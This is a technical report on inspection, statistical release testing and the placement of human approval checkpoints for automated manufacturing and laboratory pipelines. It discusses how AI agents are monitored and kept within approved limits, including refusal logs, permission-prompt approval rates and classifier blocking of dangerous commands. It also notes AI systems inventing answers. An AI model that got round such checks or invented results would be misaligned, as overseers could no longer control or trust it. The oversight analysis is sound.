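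A milled bracket starts as a block of metal that the supplier may already have tested. A metal printer forms the material and the part together. It spreads a layer of powder a few hundredths of a millimetre thick, melts the required shape with a laser and repeats. Too little laser energy can leave gaps between layers, and too much can create pores deep in the metal. A printed bracket may therefore have the right shape and still be weak inside.

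| Method | What it can find | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensional measurement with a probe or optical scanner | misplaced holes, warping, wrong thickness | flaws below the surface |
| Sensors during printing | uneven powder, unusual heat or light from the melted metal | flaws with no unusual signal, or cracks that form later |
| Computed tomography (CT), which builds a 3D image from X-rays | internal pores, trapped powder, blocked channels | very small pores and tightly closed cracks |
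| Destructive testing | the actual strength or fatigue life of the test piece | flaws in all the pieces that nobody tested |

Dimensional measurement is cheap enough to do on every part, but the measuring device should be separate from the production machine. A mill whose position scale is off by 0.1% might drill two holes in a bracket 100.1 millimetres apart instead of 100. If the mill then checks the bracket with its own probe, the same error makes the distance read as exactly 100.

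The smallest flaw that CT can find depends on the size of the part. If a scanner divides a field of view 100 millimetres wide into 2,000 points, the points are 0.05 millimetres apart. A pore usually has to cover several points before software can distinguish it from noise. If it has to cover three, the smallest detectable pore is about 0.15 millimetres wide. A piece 10 millimetres wide could be scanned ten times as finely, but a good scan of a small test piece is weak evidence about flaws elsewhere in the bracket. Thick or dense metal makes the image noisier, so flaws have to be larger to be detected.

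Sensors in the printer collect data on every layer, so even a low error rate per layer can produce false alarms on most parts. An 8-millimetre plate printed flat in layers of 0.04 millimetres has 200 layers. If the software wrongly flags 1% of good layers, the proportion of perfect plates with at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Making the software less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss more real flaws. Some flagged gaps also disappear when the laser remelts the metal while printing the next layer. These sensors are therefore most useful for detecting changes in the machine and choosing which parts to scan.

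A single miss rate can mislead because detection may depend on the size of the flaw. Suppose a detector finds all 80 of the large pores in a trial and none of the 20 small ones. Its overall miss rate is 20%, but its miss rate for small pores is 100%. If a small pore near a bolt hole can start a crack, the detector gives no protection against that failure. An operator should ask for the miss rate at each flaw size, measured in the same material at a similar thickness, and check the rate for flaws large enough to endanger the part.

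### How many tests a release decision needs

Destructive tests can show how reliable a repeated product is, but the number required is larger than many people expect. Suppose 1% of brackets fail under the required load. The chance that *n* randomly chosen brackets all pass is 0.99ⁿ. To show at least 99% reliability with 95% confidence, the operator needs enough tests to bring that chance down to 5% or less:

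0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

To show 99% reliability, the operator therefore has to test 299 brackets without a failure. Showing 90% reliability takes 29 tests, and showing 99.9% takes 2,995. A plan that allows one failure needs 473 tests to show 99%. The operator must choose that plan before testing starts, because continuing to test until the results look good would weaken the evidence.

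A good product can also fail the plan. If the true reliability is 99.9%, there is about a 26% chance that at least one of the 299 brackets fails.

The same calculation applies to inspection. If a CT system finds 29 out of 29 separate flaws of a particular size, the result supports a claim, with 95% confidence, that it detects at least 90% of flaws of that size, but not that it detects at least 99%.

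A company making 100,000 identical brackets can afford to destroy 299 of them in testing. Doing so makes no sense when a pipeline designs a new bracket for every customer, because the company would have to make 300 to sell one. One successful test of a new design shows only that its reliability is at least 5%, with 95% confidence, so the operator learns almost nothing from it unless they have other evidence about the design.

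Testing 299 different designs once each can still be worthwhile, but it gives evidence about the pipeline as a whole. If the operator picks the designs at random from the pipeline's output and all of them pass, the operator can again be 95% confident that at least 99% of the brackets it makes would pass that test. The remaining failures could all be in one kind of bracket, such as the thinnest ones. The claim also stops being reliable if the software changes or customers start asking for different things.

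### What can be qualified instead of each design

When every product is different, the operator can test what the products have in common. Engineers call this qualification, which means gathering evidence in advance that a material or process gives acceptable results within stated limits.

For a printed metal, the operator can print standard bars and pull them until they break. Aircraft engineers often use a strength value that at least 99% of the material should exceed, with 95% confidence. These are the same percentages as before, so engineers who make no assumption about how the strengths are distributed again need 299 measurements. Destroying 299 simple bars is much cheaper than destroying 299 finished products, and engineers can use the result for many designs.

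The result applies only to the process that made the bars. The operator has to keep the powder specification, laser settings, gas flow and heat treatment the same, and repeat some of the tests after a significant change. Printing and testing a few bars beside each batch of parts can show whether the process has drifted. A thin wall cools differently from a thick bar and its metal may have different properties, so some of the test pieces should be as thin as the thinnest wall the pipeline may print.

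As the next step up, the operator might qualify a family of designs, such as wall brackets between 4 and 12 millimetres thick with a standard bolt pattern, for static loads up to 400 newtons. The tests should concentrate on difficult combinations, such as the thinnest plate with the longest arm and the heaviest load, and include vibration. The operator could then release a new bracket within those limits after a dimensional check and a proof test, in which a machine applies perhaps 500 newtons and checks that the bracket returns to its original shape. The proof test would reveal a badly weakened bracket without destroying a sound one, but it wouldn't show how long the bracket would last on a running pump. A bracket outside the limits would need new tests.

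Chemical products are often easier to release batch by batch. A few drops from a well-stirred solution represent the whole batch, so the pipeline can test every batch and still sell nearly all of it. Powders can separate by particle size, so they need samples from several places. The choice of test still matters, because measuring a dye's colour would not reveal a colourless toxic impurity.

### Whether laboratory agents act on the actual outcome

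A correct measurement only helps if the software acts on it. *Labference*, a technical report dated 2 November 2026, tests whether robots in a simulated laboratory choose their next action based on what has actually happened. For example, two tubes in a centrifuge have to sit opposite each other to balance it. If the plan puts them in slots 1 and 7 of 12 but the first tube goes into slot 2, the second has to go into slot 8. A robot that still follows the plan will unbalance the centrifuge.

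The published results cover a simpler weighing task. A sample is on a scale, and the robot has to reach a target by adding one of four weights, of 10, 20, 50 or 100 grams. Two of the systems were vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, and each had trained on 180 demonstrations:

| System | Trials | Chose the correct weight | Completed the task |
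|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 50 | 20% | 16% |
| GR00T-N1.5 | 50 | 18% | 8% |
| Control by a GPT model | 10 | 100% | 80% |

Choosing a weight at random would be right 25% of the time, so the two trained systems show no sign of using the scale's reading. In one trial, the scale read 170 grams and the target was 180, but π0.5 moved the 100-gram weight onto the scale. It would have passed a check of only whether the robot had picked up a weight and put it down correctly.

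The GPT system did much better, and its two failures came from dropping the weight. But ten correct choices out of ten are consistent with a true rate as low as about 74%, by the same calculation as for the brackets. Each trial also needed around 30 minutes of computing for about 50 seconds of movement, and the simulation paused while the system computed, whereas a real reaction would continue.

These are early results on an easy task. *Labference* plans a stricter test but has not yet reported results. The test will change only the reading, keeping the goal and layout the same, to see whether the robot's choice changes too. Until a pipeline has such tests, ordinary code should calculate simple next steps like the missing weight, and the robot should confirm the new reading before it continues.

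### Keeping false results out of the loop

The simplest protection is to measure a reference sample whose correct result is already known. For the dye pipeline this could be a sealed vial of a stable dye, and for the bracket pipeline a steel block of certified size. The 8-nanometre error would be obvious as soon as the spectrophotometer measured the vial. The pipeline should then stop releasing products and learning from results, and mark every result since the last correct reference measurement as suspect. The reference should be similar to the products, because an instrument can be accurate at 500 nanometres and wrong at 700.

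Blind controls test both the instrument and the software that interprets its results. The operator adds samples with known contents to the queue without identifying them to the software. A laboratory like the A-Lab could submit mixtures of known compounds labelled as attempts to make a new target, and count how often the software reports finding the target.

This false-positive rate matters more as the targets get harder. Suppose the software finds the target in 90% of samples that contain it and wrongly reports it in 10% of those that don't. If 30 recipes in 100 work, close to the A-Lab's corrected figure, the software will on average report 27 real successes and 7 false ones. If the laboratory moves on to harder targets and only 5 recipes in 100 work, the software will report 4.5 real successes and 9.5 false ones. About two thirds of its reported discoveries will then be wrong, even though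 its error rates haven't changed.

A second measurement method helps most when it can resolve the specific doubt left by the first. Leeman and colleagues point out that many chemical societies require a measurement of a new material's composition as well as its structure. Measuring composition would expose a product with the wrong proportions of metals, but it wouldn't distinguish ordered and disordered versions with the same composition, and in a mixed powder it might give only the average of all the compounds. Szymanski and colleagues suggest adding electron microscopy and mass spectrometry to future laboratories. If a second method is too expensive to use on everything, the operator can reserve it for products about to be released, surprising results, and a random selection of the rest. The selection should include rejected products, or nobody will discover if the pipeline is throwing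 away good ones.

Finally, every product needs an identifier that stays with it through the whole process, such as a number engraved on the bracket or a barcode on the vial. The record under that identifier should include the design, the signed machine instructions, the batch of raw material, the sensor logs, the raw measurements and the version of the software that interpreted them. It should also list the later designs that relied on the result. If an instrument proves faulty, the operator can recall the affected products, remove the bad data and retrain the surrogate model.

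Raw measurements are especially important to keep. The A-Lab's critics could challenge its conclusions, and its own researchers could later correct them, because both groups had the diffraction patterns. If the laboratory had stored only the software's interpretations of the patterns, someone would have had to make the powders again to check the results.

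## Deciding where a person must approve

Testing a finished product can keep a bad bracket from reaching the customer, but it can't undo an explosion or the production of a poison, so people have to make some decisions earlier. A checkpoint is a point where the pipeline can't continue until a person decides. Every checkpoint causes delay, so the operator should choose the few places where a person's decision is likely to change the outcome.

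### Seven places to put a checkpoint

| What the person decides on | What they can see | What they can still prevent or undo | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each action | one command, such as "heat to 70 °C", often without its purpose | that action, but not earlier ones | a wait before every step |
| Each design | the shape or molecule and its predicted performance | everything except the computing | a wait for every product |
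| A campaign's limits | the goal, materials, ranges and number of runs, but no individual designs | the whole campaign | one wait per campaign |
| A change of scale | measurements from small runs and a new hazard calculation | the larger run | one wait per increase |
| Exceptions only | an alarm and the state of the equipment | whatever the fault has not already spoiled | none until something stops |
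| A random sample | a few complete designs or products | the sampled items, and later ones if they share a fault | little, if the rest continue |
| Final release | the finished product and its test results | the sale, but not the waste or an accident during production | one wait per product or batch |

An operator should usually combine these checkpoints. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review of how people control AI agents, describes approval before an action, review after it, and escalation when a risk signal appears. For an agent that writes documents, reviewing afterwards may be nearly as safe as approving beforehand, because the reviewer can delete a bad file. When a pipeline mixes chemicals, a reviewer can't undo the result that way.

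Requiring a person to approve each action may not be the most cautious choice, because the person sees so little at a time. A chemist who approves "add 20 millilitres" and then "heat to 70 °C" may not see that the two steps together are dangerous. The best figures on this come from software. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those commands were probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. But according to Hyrax's account of the same announcement, testers blocked only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while an automatic classifier blocked 937.

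Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, compared with 3% of its individual prompts. Hyrax infers that people read plans carefully and click through prompts. This is plausible, although people may also reject a safe plan because they would prefer a different one. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in letting its agent run for longer. Still, if approvals are a formality, the agent's real autonomy is higher than its stated level, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out. (The next section covers automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without adequate checking.)

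Involving people only in exceptions has the opposite weakness, because an escape, meaning a faulty design that passes every check, never triggers an exception. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026) had people at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory take over a robot arm remotely after staged faults. Using a 3D mouse and a camera on the robot's wrist, the operators finished an interrupted transfer, replaced a missing vial holder and picked up a dropped vial. This is a good way to rescue a run without sending someone into a hazardous area, but an operator who sees a vial on its side has no particular reason to ask whether its contents are safe to heat.

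### What the waiting costs

Suppose one cycle of designing, making and testing dyes takes two hours, and each request for approval waits 22 hours for an answer. If every cycle needs approval, ten cycles take:

10 × (22 + 2) = 240 hours

If one approval covers all ten, they take:

22 + 10 × 2 = 42 hours

Almost all of the difference is time spent waiting for approval, so the operator should find out why approval takes 22 hours before removing the checkpoint. If someone on duty could answer within 15 minutes, ten approvals would bring the total to at most 22.5 hours, less than the total with one 22-hour approval.

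The faster schedule also lets a mistake repeat. If the limits specify the wrong solvent, all ten cycles use it. A second checkpoint after the first cycle would catch many such mistakes and bring the total to 64 hours, still about a quarter of 240. Letting the other cycles continue during that review would save the extra 22 hours, but the reviewer's answer would arrive at hour 46, four hours after the campaign ended and too late to stop any of the cycles.

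### One approval and 465 tool calls in Toronto

The University of Toronto study *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, dated 20 November 2026, describes in detail a campaign that ran under a single approval of its limits. The campaign tested six oxidant systems, each at four strengths, to find which produced the most of a particular azo dye. With four controls, the screen used 28 small wells on a plate. The agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, had proposed the screen, and chemists reviewed it. People then prepared the reactions by hand, stopped them after 16 hours and filtered the products.

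The agent's job began once the plate was in the measuring instrument, which separates each mixture and identifies its components partly by their mass. The agent chose a well to measure, interpreted the result and chose the next well. Before it could start, a researcher had to approve a card listing the goal, the wells, the measurement method, the sample volume and the maximum number of measurements. A separate switch allowed the agent to use the instrument. After that, software checked each request against the approved limits, and no person had to approve it.

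During the campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the software refused or deferred 12:

| Reason | Requests | What the refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher had not switched on agent execution | 1 | a measurement without permission |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | a second set of limits for the same experiment |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | two sessions competing for it |
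| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | an endless loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | paying twice for one measurement |
| The queue was full | 1 | more than 20 waiting runs |

When the switch was off, the agent posted its request for the researcher to review instead of looking for another way in. Later, it worked for 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from a researcher, submitting 13 wells and analysing 16 results. It correctly flagged two failed sample transfers and identified potassium permanganate as the best oxidant by a wide margin. A separate analysis of the same data gave the same result, and three chemists found the dye identification consistent with the evidence. But each condition had only one well, so the result provides little evidence of how repeatable the chemistry is.

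This is encouraging evidence that an agent can do useful work within approved limits, but weaker evidence that the limits would stop a bad agent. All 12 refusals came in the first 52 minutes, so the software had nothing to refuse during the long unattended period. Many of the 465 calls only read or analysed data. Of the 31 measurements the agent submitted, 11 took place before the researcher approved the campaign, through a separate route for single measurements.

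In the study, the researcher approved a limit of 20 measurements, then about 20 minutes later asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the change went straight into the campaign record and bypassed the approval step. The campaign used exactly 20 measurements, so the change did no harm. But approval guarantees little if someone can edit the limits without going through it. A pipeline should make amendments easy to request and put the approved limits in the signed package that the equipment checks before a run.

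Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop control during the physical campaign, so the campaign provides no evidence that either works. The emergency stop is designed to block later requests but let a measurement already under way finish. This is fine for a tiny sample in a measuring instrument but would be dangerous for an overheating reactor, which needs interlocks that act immediately.

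The software checks also didn't assess chemical hazards, which mattered little here because people had already run the reactions. If the agent had also been mixing the chemicals, somebody would have had to assess the hazards before approving the campaign.

The limit a person approves can also change how an agent behaves, and a generous limit set as a precaution may slow the search. The Toronto researchers replayed the recorded measurements in 23 simulated campaigns with different measurement limits. When allowed eight or more measurements, the agent always found the best well, typically at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. But when it could measure all 28 wells, it worked through the plate in order and reached the best one at its 21st measurement. The researchers tested that limit only once, so this result may not be typical.

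### Choosing which designs to review

A person who approves only the campaign does not see the individual designs. Suppose a pipeline produces 1,000 bracket designs a day, 20 of them faulty. Automatic checks reject 18 of the faulty designs and, for simplicity, none of the good ones. The other 982 designs go forward, including 2 faulty ones. A person takes ten minutes to review a design and notices 80% of the faults.

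Reviewing all 982 takes 164 hours a day, the full-time work of about 20 people, and leaves an average of 0.4 faulty designs. Now suppose software gives each design a risk score, and people review only the 50 riskiest. If those 50 contain 70% of the remaining faults, the number of escapes is:

2 − 2 × 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.88

This takes 8.3 hours. The result depends heavily on the score:

| What people review | Share of remaining faults in the reviewed group | Hours per day | Escapes per day |
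|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0% | 0 | 2 |
| all 982 designs | 100% | 164 | 0.4 |
| the riskiest 50, good score | 70% | 8.3 | 0.88 |
| the riskiest 50, poor score | 30% | 8.3 | 1.52 |
| 50 at random | about 5% | 8.3 | 1.92 |

Reviewers using the poor score prevent fewer than half as many escapes in the same 8.3 hours. If the score rates the faulty designs as the safest, they prevent none. This can easily happen when the score comes from the simulation that missed the faults. It happened with the software that selected which parts of the Sleipner platform engineers should check.

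*Auditing the Judge* (2026), a paper on checking AI answers, gives a formula for the fault rate among the items that nobody reviews:

unreviewed fault rate = overall fault rate × (1 − share of faults selected) ÷ (1 − share of items reviewed)

The overall fault rate for the brackets is 2 in 982, or 1 in 491. Using the good score to choose which designs to review lowers the rate among the unreviewed designs to about 1 in 1,550, and using the poor score lowers it to about 1 in 670. Choosing at random leaves it at 1 in 491, because review then covers the same share of the faults as of the designs.

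Random review is therefore a poor way to catch rare faults, but it is the fairest way to measure how many there are. On about nine days in ten, a random 50 of the 982 designs will include no faulty ones. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) found the same pattern in checks of written claims, where partial audits were least informative for large documents with few hidden errors. An operator learns very little from one clean sample, but three months of samples can be informative.

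The random sample also tests the risk score. In most pipelines, people learn that a design was faulty only if they review it. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) accounts for this in its method for limiting the share of errors that escape. If people review only high-scoring designs, every faulty design they find will have a high score, and the score will look excellent. A few random reviews each day can reveal faulty designs with low scores. The operator can also submit designs with known faults and check how the score ranks them.

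Even a good risk score can be a poor guide to what people should review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) distinguishes the chance that an item is wrong from the benefit of reviewing it. For example, a bracket may have a high risk score because nobody knows how its metal responds to vibration. A reviewer can't learn that by studying the geometry file for ten minutes, so the bracket should go to a vibration test. The reviewer's time is better spent on a bracket with an ambiguous load or an odd mounting position.

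Improving the automatic checks may help more than hiring reviewers. If the checks caught 19 of the 20 faulty designs instead of 18, reviewing the riskiest 50 would leave 0.44 escapes a day, assuming the score still flagged 70% of the remaining faults. That is almost as good as having 20 people read every design.

The pipeline also has to produce no more designs than its reviewers can check. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer, and slowing the system, pausing low-priority agents or adding staff when the load exceeds it. Checking fifty designs at ten minutes each takes one reviewer more than a working day, so a pipeline that doubles its output needs a second reviewer or has to slow down.

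### Rules for placing a checkpoint

The same arithmetic gives a rough value for any checkpoint:

harm prevented = chance of a fault × share the automatic checks miss × share the person catches × harm that nobody can undo later

For the brackets, the first three numbers are 2%, 10% and 80%, which multiply to 0.16%. A ten-minute review of every design therefore saves time overall if an escape causes more than about 100 hours of work. For the 50 designs with the highest scores, the threshold is about 7.4 hours. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) uses a similar break-even calculation for checking AI drafts. In its test of AI reviewers, checking a whole draft took 27 minutes and an escaped error caused 10 hours of work, so full checking saved time overall once more than 4.5% of drafts had an error.

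Each of the four considerations that should decide where people approve changes part of this formula.

The last term grows with severity. Comparing hours makes sense when the worst outcome is a scrapped bracket, but not when someone could die. A person should approve any design or process whose failure could kill, however rarely the automatic checks miss a fault.

Because some steps cannot be reversed, the best time for a person to decide is just before the last point at which stopping still prevents the harm. For an ordinary bracket, that is before shipping; for a reaction that may run away, before the reagents are mixed; and for a possible poison, before production. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) reserves human approval for high-consequence actions such as payments and deletions. It also warns that a consent screen at the start of a workflow is not enough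 oversight by itself, because people must be able to interrupt later.

The first two terms are unreliable for a class of product the pipeline has never made. The operator can't assume that 2% of those designs are faulty, or that the checks catch 90% of the faults.

Weak automatic checks increase the second term. People should review what the software can't judge well, such as whether a requirement is missing or what a customer wants a molecule for. Having a chemist add up the volumes again would mostly waste their time.

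Aviation regulators have turned similar considerations into a working procedure. The UK's Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) can't check every calculation behind a new aircraft, so it has to decide which parts to examine. The CAA's guidance, *AMC 21.B.100(a) and 21.A.15(b)(6)*, divides a project into items and places each in one of four risk classes. The table combines its two steps. The first number in each cell applies to items that are not critical to safety or the environment, and the second to critical ones:

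| The design organisation's record | Neither novel nor complex | Novel or complex | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 / 1 | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Medium | 1 / 2 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Low or unknown | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 3 / 4 |

In Class 1 the CAA doesn't check the item, and in Class 2 it typically reviews a small part of the data. In Class 3 it reviews a large part and takes part in some tests or audits. In Class 4 it also interprets the test results in detail and takes part in a large number of tests or audits.

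The definitions are as useful as the table, and an operator could adopt all of them for a pipeline immediately. A technology counts as novel if it is new to the company using it, even if competitors know it well. Replacing a test with a simulation or changing software can also count as novel. An analysis can count as complex if it is sensitive to its assumptions and could leave only a small safety margin, as is true of analyses of many brackets that an agent has optimised for weight. A company without a known record gets the same treatment as one with a poor record.

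Class 1 needs some care because it lets a critical item through without the regulator's involvement if the company has a strong record and nothing is novel or complex. The company's own engineers have already examined that item, whereas nobody has examined an item from an unreviewed pipeline. The CAA's *AMC No 1 to 21.B.100(b) Level of involvement (LoI)* is the better model for a pipeline because, for minor changes and repairs, it puts every critical case in the highest of three classes, whatever the company's experience.

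### Whether people should give up more decisions over time

Some scientists want people to set the goals and judge the results however well the machines perform. Le Cong of Stanford University told the biotechnology magazine GEN that a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. He expects an AI that interprets everything to start filling gaps with invented answers. He wants scientists to set the objectives and constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI handles routine execution. He also suggests adding an instruction that any action not stated in the protocol needs human approval. Cong co-founded LabOS, a company whose approach fits this division of labour, but his concern about invented answers is a serious one.

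A framework in the journal *SLAS Technology* goes further. According to R&D World, it treats fully blind automation as ethically unacceptable and requires human validation at every transition between designing, building, testing and learning, which makes four checkpoints per cycle. If each checkpoint had a 22-hour wait, the ten two-hour cycles would take 900 hours instead of 42. The framework may not require the machines to stop that long for every validation, but an operator who follows it will need people who can answer quickly.

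Other proposals would give machines more autonomy as evidence of their reliability accumulates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. It proposes basing the amount of oversight on risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. *Safe-SDL* proposes that laboratories move between levels of autonomy when a system has demonstrated competence, not on a timetable. The system would call in a person when it approached the edge of its permitted range or encountered something new.

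Both sides want people to choose the goals and limits, and both accept that routine steps can run automatically. They disagree mainly over whether a good track record is ever a reason for people to stop judging individual results.

The most direct evidence comes from software research. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearchClaw*, tested a system that runs machine-learning experiments and writes papers about them. They compared seven levels of human involvement on ten topics, and an AI judge graded the papers:

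| Human involvement | Topics with an acceptable paper |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 10 |
| Guidance at three points before the experiments | 3 of 10 |
| Guidance at three points after the experiments | 3 of 10 |
| Pauses between phases | 3 of 10 |
| Three fixed checkpoints | 5 of 10 |
| Approval at every stage | 5 of 10 |
| Guidance at six chosen points, before and after | 7 of 10 |

The paper reports higher percentages for some arrangements because it leaves out runs that produced no valid paper. Ten topics are too few to separate the close scores, and the text and the table give different figures for how often people intervened. The arrangements also differed in the advice people gave as well as in the number of checkpoints. People gave specific advice at the six chosen points, while many of the approvals at every stage added no information. The results still suggest that a few well-informed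 decisions are more valuable than many routine ones, and that people are useful at both the start and the end of an experiment.

One of the topics supports Cong's point about interpretation. The fully automatic system compared eight statistical methods and got zero for all of them. Its number checker accepted the zeros because they were real measurements. In the guided run, a person told the system to check whether the methods produced different outcomes, and it did the experiment properly. A person could give the same instruction for a dye campaign in which every sample turned out identical.

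Justifying less review also requires a long record. Suppose the operator wants 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 1,000 released brackets are faulty, and reviewers notice 80% of faults. They would have to review about 3,740 randomly chosen designs without finding a fault, which takes 75 working days at 50 a day. In the example above, where 2 designs in 982 are faulty, reviewers would almost certainly find some faults, and the operator should keep the review. For a large reactor that runs once a week, building such a record would take about 70 years.

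It is therefore sensible to widen autonomy as evidence accumulates for small, frequent and recoverable products, but that evidence will rarely justify removing approval for large or lethal ones. The operator should widen one limit at a time, such as the range of thicknesses, and write down in advance what evidence would justify it. The earlier review should resume automatically after an escaped defect or when a new model or material is introduced. EASA (2024), the European Union's aviation regulator, likewise revisits its level of involvement when problems or unforeseen features appear during a project.

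An operator should never give a pipeline more autonomy because of its approval rate unless somebody has independently checked a sample of the approved work. AutoResearchClaw, for example, has a feature that learns from past approvals and pauses less often at stages where the researcher nearly always agrees. This saves time if the researcher agrees because the work is good, but the pauses will also become rarer if the researcher has stopped reading the work before approving it.

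### Four cases

The rules give quite different answers for four jobs that the same company might take on:

| Job | Worst likely harm | Last chance to prevent it | Novelty | Automatic checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall bracket in a tested family | a pump falls | before shipping | low | strong |
| Bracket for an aircraft's control cable | loss of the aircraft | before flight | high | weak on fatigue and missing loads |
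| Known dye reaction in 5-millilitre vials | a burst vial inside an enclosure | before the reagents meet | low | strong, with measured heats |
| New reaction in a 100-litre reactor | deaths | before the reagents meet | high | weak |

An engineer should approve the limits for the wall bracket family once, including the loads, vibration, bolt pattern and permitted locations. Software can then release each bracket after it passes the dimensional check and proof test described in the previous section. People should review the riskiest designs and a small random sample, and when they reject a design, they should look for others like it. An order for a bracket to hang the pump above a hospital bed is outside the family, so an engineer should decide on it individually.

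The cable bracket is critical, though it may look almost the same. If the pipeline has no record in aviation and uses a new design method with a complex analysis, the CAA's table puts the bracket in Class 4. The company's own engineer should approve the design before production and again, with the test results, before release. Those two approvals might add 44 hours, much less than the fatigue tests take. A good record may later reduce the regulator's involvement, but the company should keep its own review of every critical design.

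The Toronto arrangement, with a chemical hazard assessment added, suits the known dye reaction. A chemist approves the reagents, the vial size, the maximum temperature and the number of runs, and the pipeline does its ten cycles without further approval. It should stop for any unexplained rise in temperature. The chemist judges the results before anyone uses them to set up the next campaign.

For the new reaction, a person should approve each increase in scale, and each approval should cover only the batch size on the form. The approver needs the measured heat of reaction, the decomposition temperature and the cooling capacity of the larger vessel, and the pipeline should not request approval until it has all three. A signature without those measurements would add little, since even the chemist who ran the test batches at T2 Laboratories didn't know about the second reaction. The approver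 should also be someone who doesn't lose money by refusing. If the company goes from 5 millilitres to 100 millilitres, then to 2 litres and then to 100 litres, three approvals at 22 hours each add 66 hours.

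## Keeping human reviewers able to catch errors

If a chemist has approved 400 syntheses in a row, the record looks the same whether the chemist checked all 400 and found them sound or stopped reading after the first 50. In the second case, the checkpoint still delays production but only records that somebody consented. The operator can tell the difference only by finding out how the chemist responds to a bad design.

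*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gave the original explanation of why people who review automated work get worse at it. Companies automate a task because a machine does it better, then ask a person to check the machine. That person no longer does the task, so they lose the practice that checking depends on, and they have to stay alert for faults that rarely occur. If the company chose the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, Bainbridge argues, the person checking it has "an impossible task". She was writing mainly about operators who watch chemical plants in real time. Her argument applies less strongly to someone approving a bracket design, who has time to stop and think.

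### Accepting the software's answer

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) explains that automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. A reviewer may approve a weak bracket because the software rated it safe, or may never think about vibration because no check covered it.

The clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. To build trust, the first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

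A good pipeline would be wrong much less often than 12 times in 40, and an engineer can check a stress calculation in a way that a radiologist can't check a suggested category. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies but no automation bias in four others. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker for experts doing their normal work. But Dratsch's participants were radiologists reading mammograms, so expertise alone doesn't prevent automation bias.

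*Bias in the Loop* (2025) reports a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. An operator who requires a two-page form to reject a design but only one click to approve it should therefore expect reviewers to approve more faulty designs.

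### Missing faults because they are rare

People also miss things simply because those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. They missed it 7% of the time when it appeared in 50% of images, and 30% of the time when it appeared in 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people could distinguish them from their surroundings about as well as when they were common, but were much more inclined to answer that nothing was there. The average shift was 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large, but smaller studies reported bigger shifts, so the true figure may be lower. Professionals such as radiologists and airport screeners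 did not differ reliably from novices.

People miss rare targets partly because their attention wanders. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared 10% or 50% of the time. They attribute most misses of rare targets to lapses in attention.

In the earlier bracket example, 2 of the 982 designs that passed the automatic checks were faulty, about 0.2%. Caruso and colleagues tested no condition rarer than 1%. Searching a picture also takes seconds and involves no calculation, so rarity could have a smaller effect on a ten-minute design review. Still, the effect is another reason to use a good risk score. If the 50 designs with the highest scores contain 70% of the faults, about 3% of the designs the reviewer sees are faulty, rather than 0.2%.

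### Too many alarms

Someone supervising a running pipeline may have the opposite problem of too many alarms. *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, in Chemical Processing, describes two experiments that Louisiana State University ran on a simulated liquid pipeline. In the first, students responded equally fast at one, two, five and ten alarms per ten minutes, but more slowly at 20. The second tested working operators for an hour at higher rates. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) reports that it had 25 participants and found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes.

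The operators took an average of 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest alarm rate and almost 26 at the highest. Handling thirty alarms one at a time at 26 seconds each would take 13 minutes, and a queue did form at that rate. The operators protected the urgent alarms by spending less time on the minor ones. They had no other duties, so an operator who also loads reagents and answers the phone will fall behind sooner. Industry guidance sets a stricter goal of less than one alarm per ten minutes in normal running.

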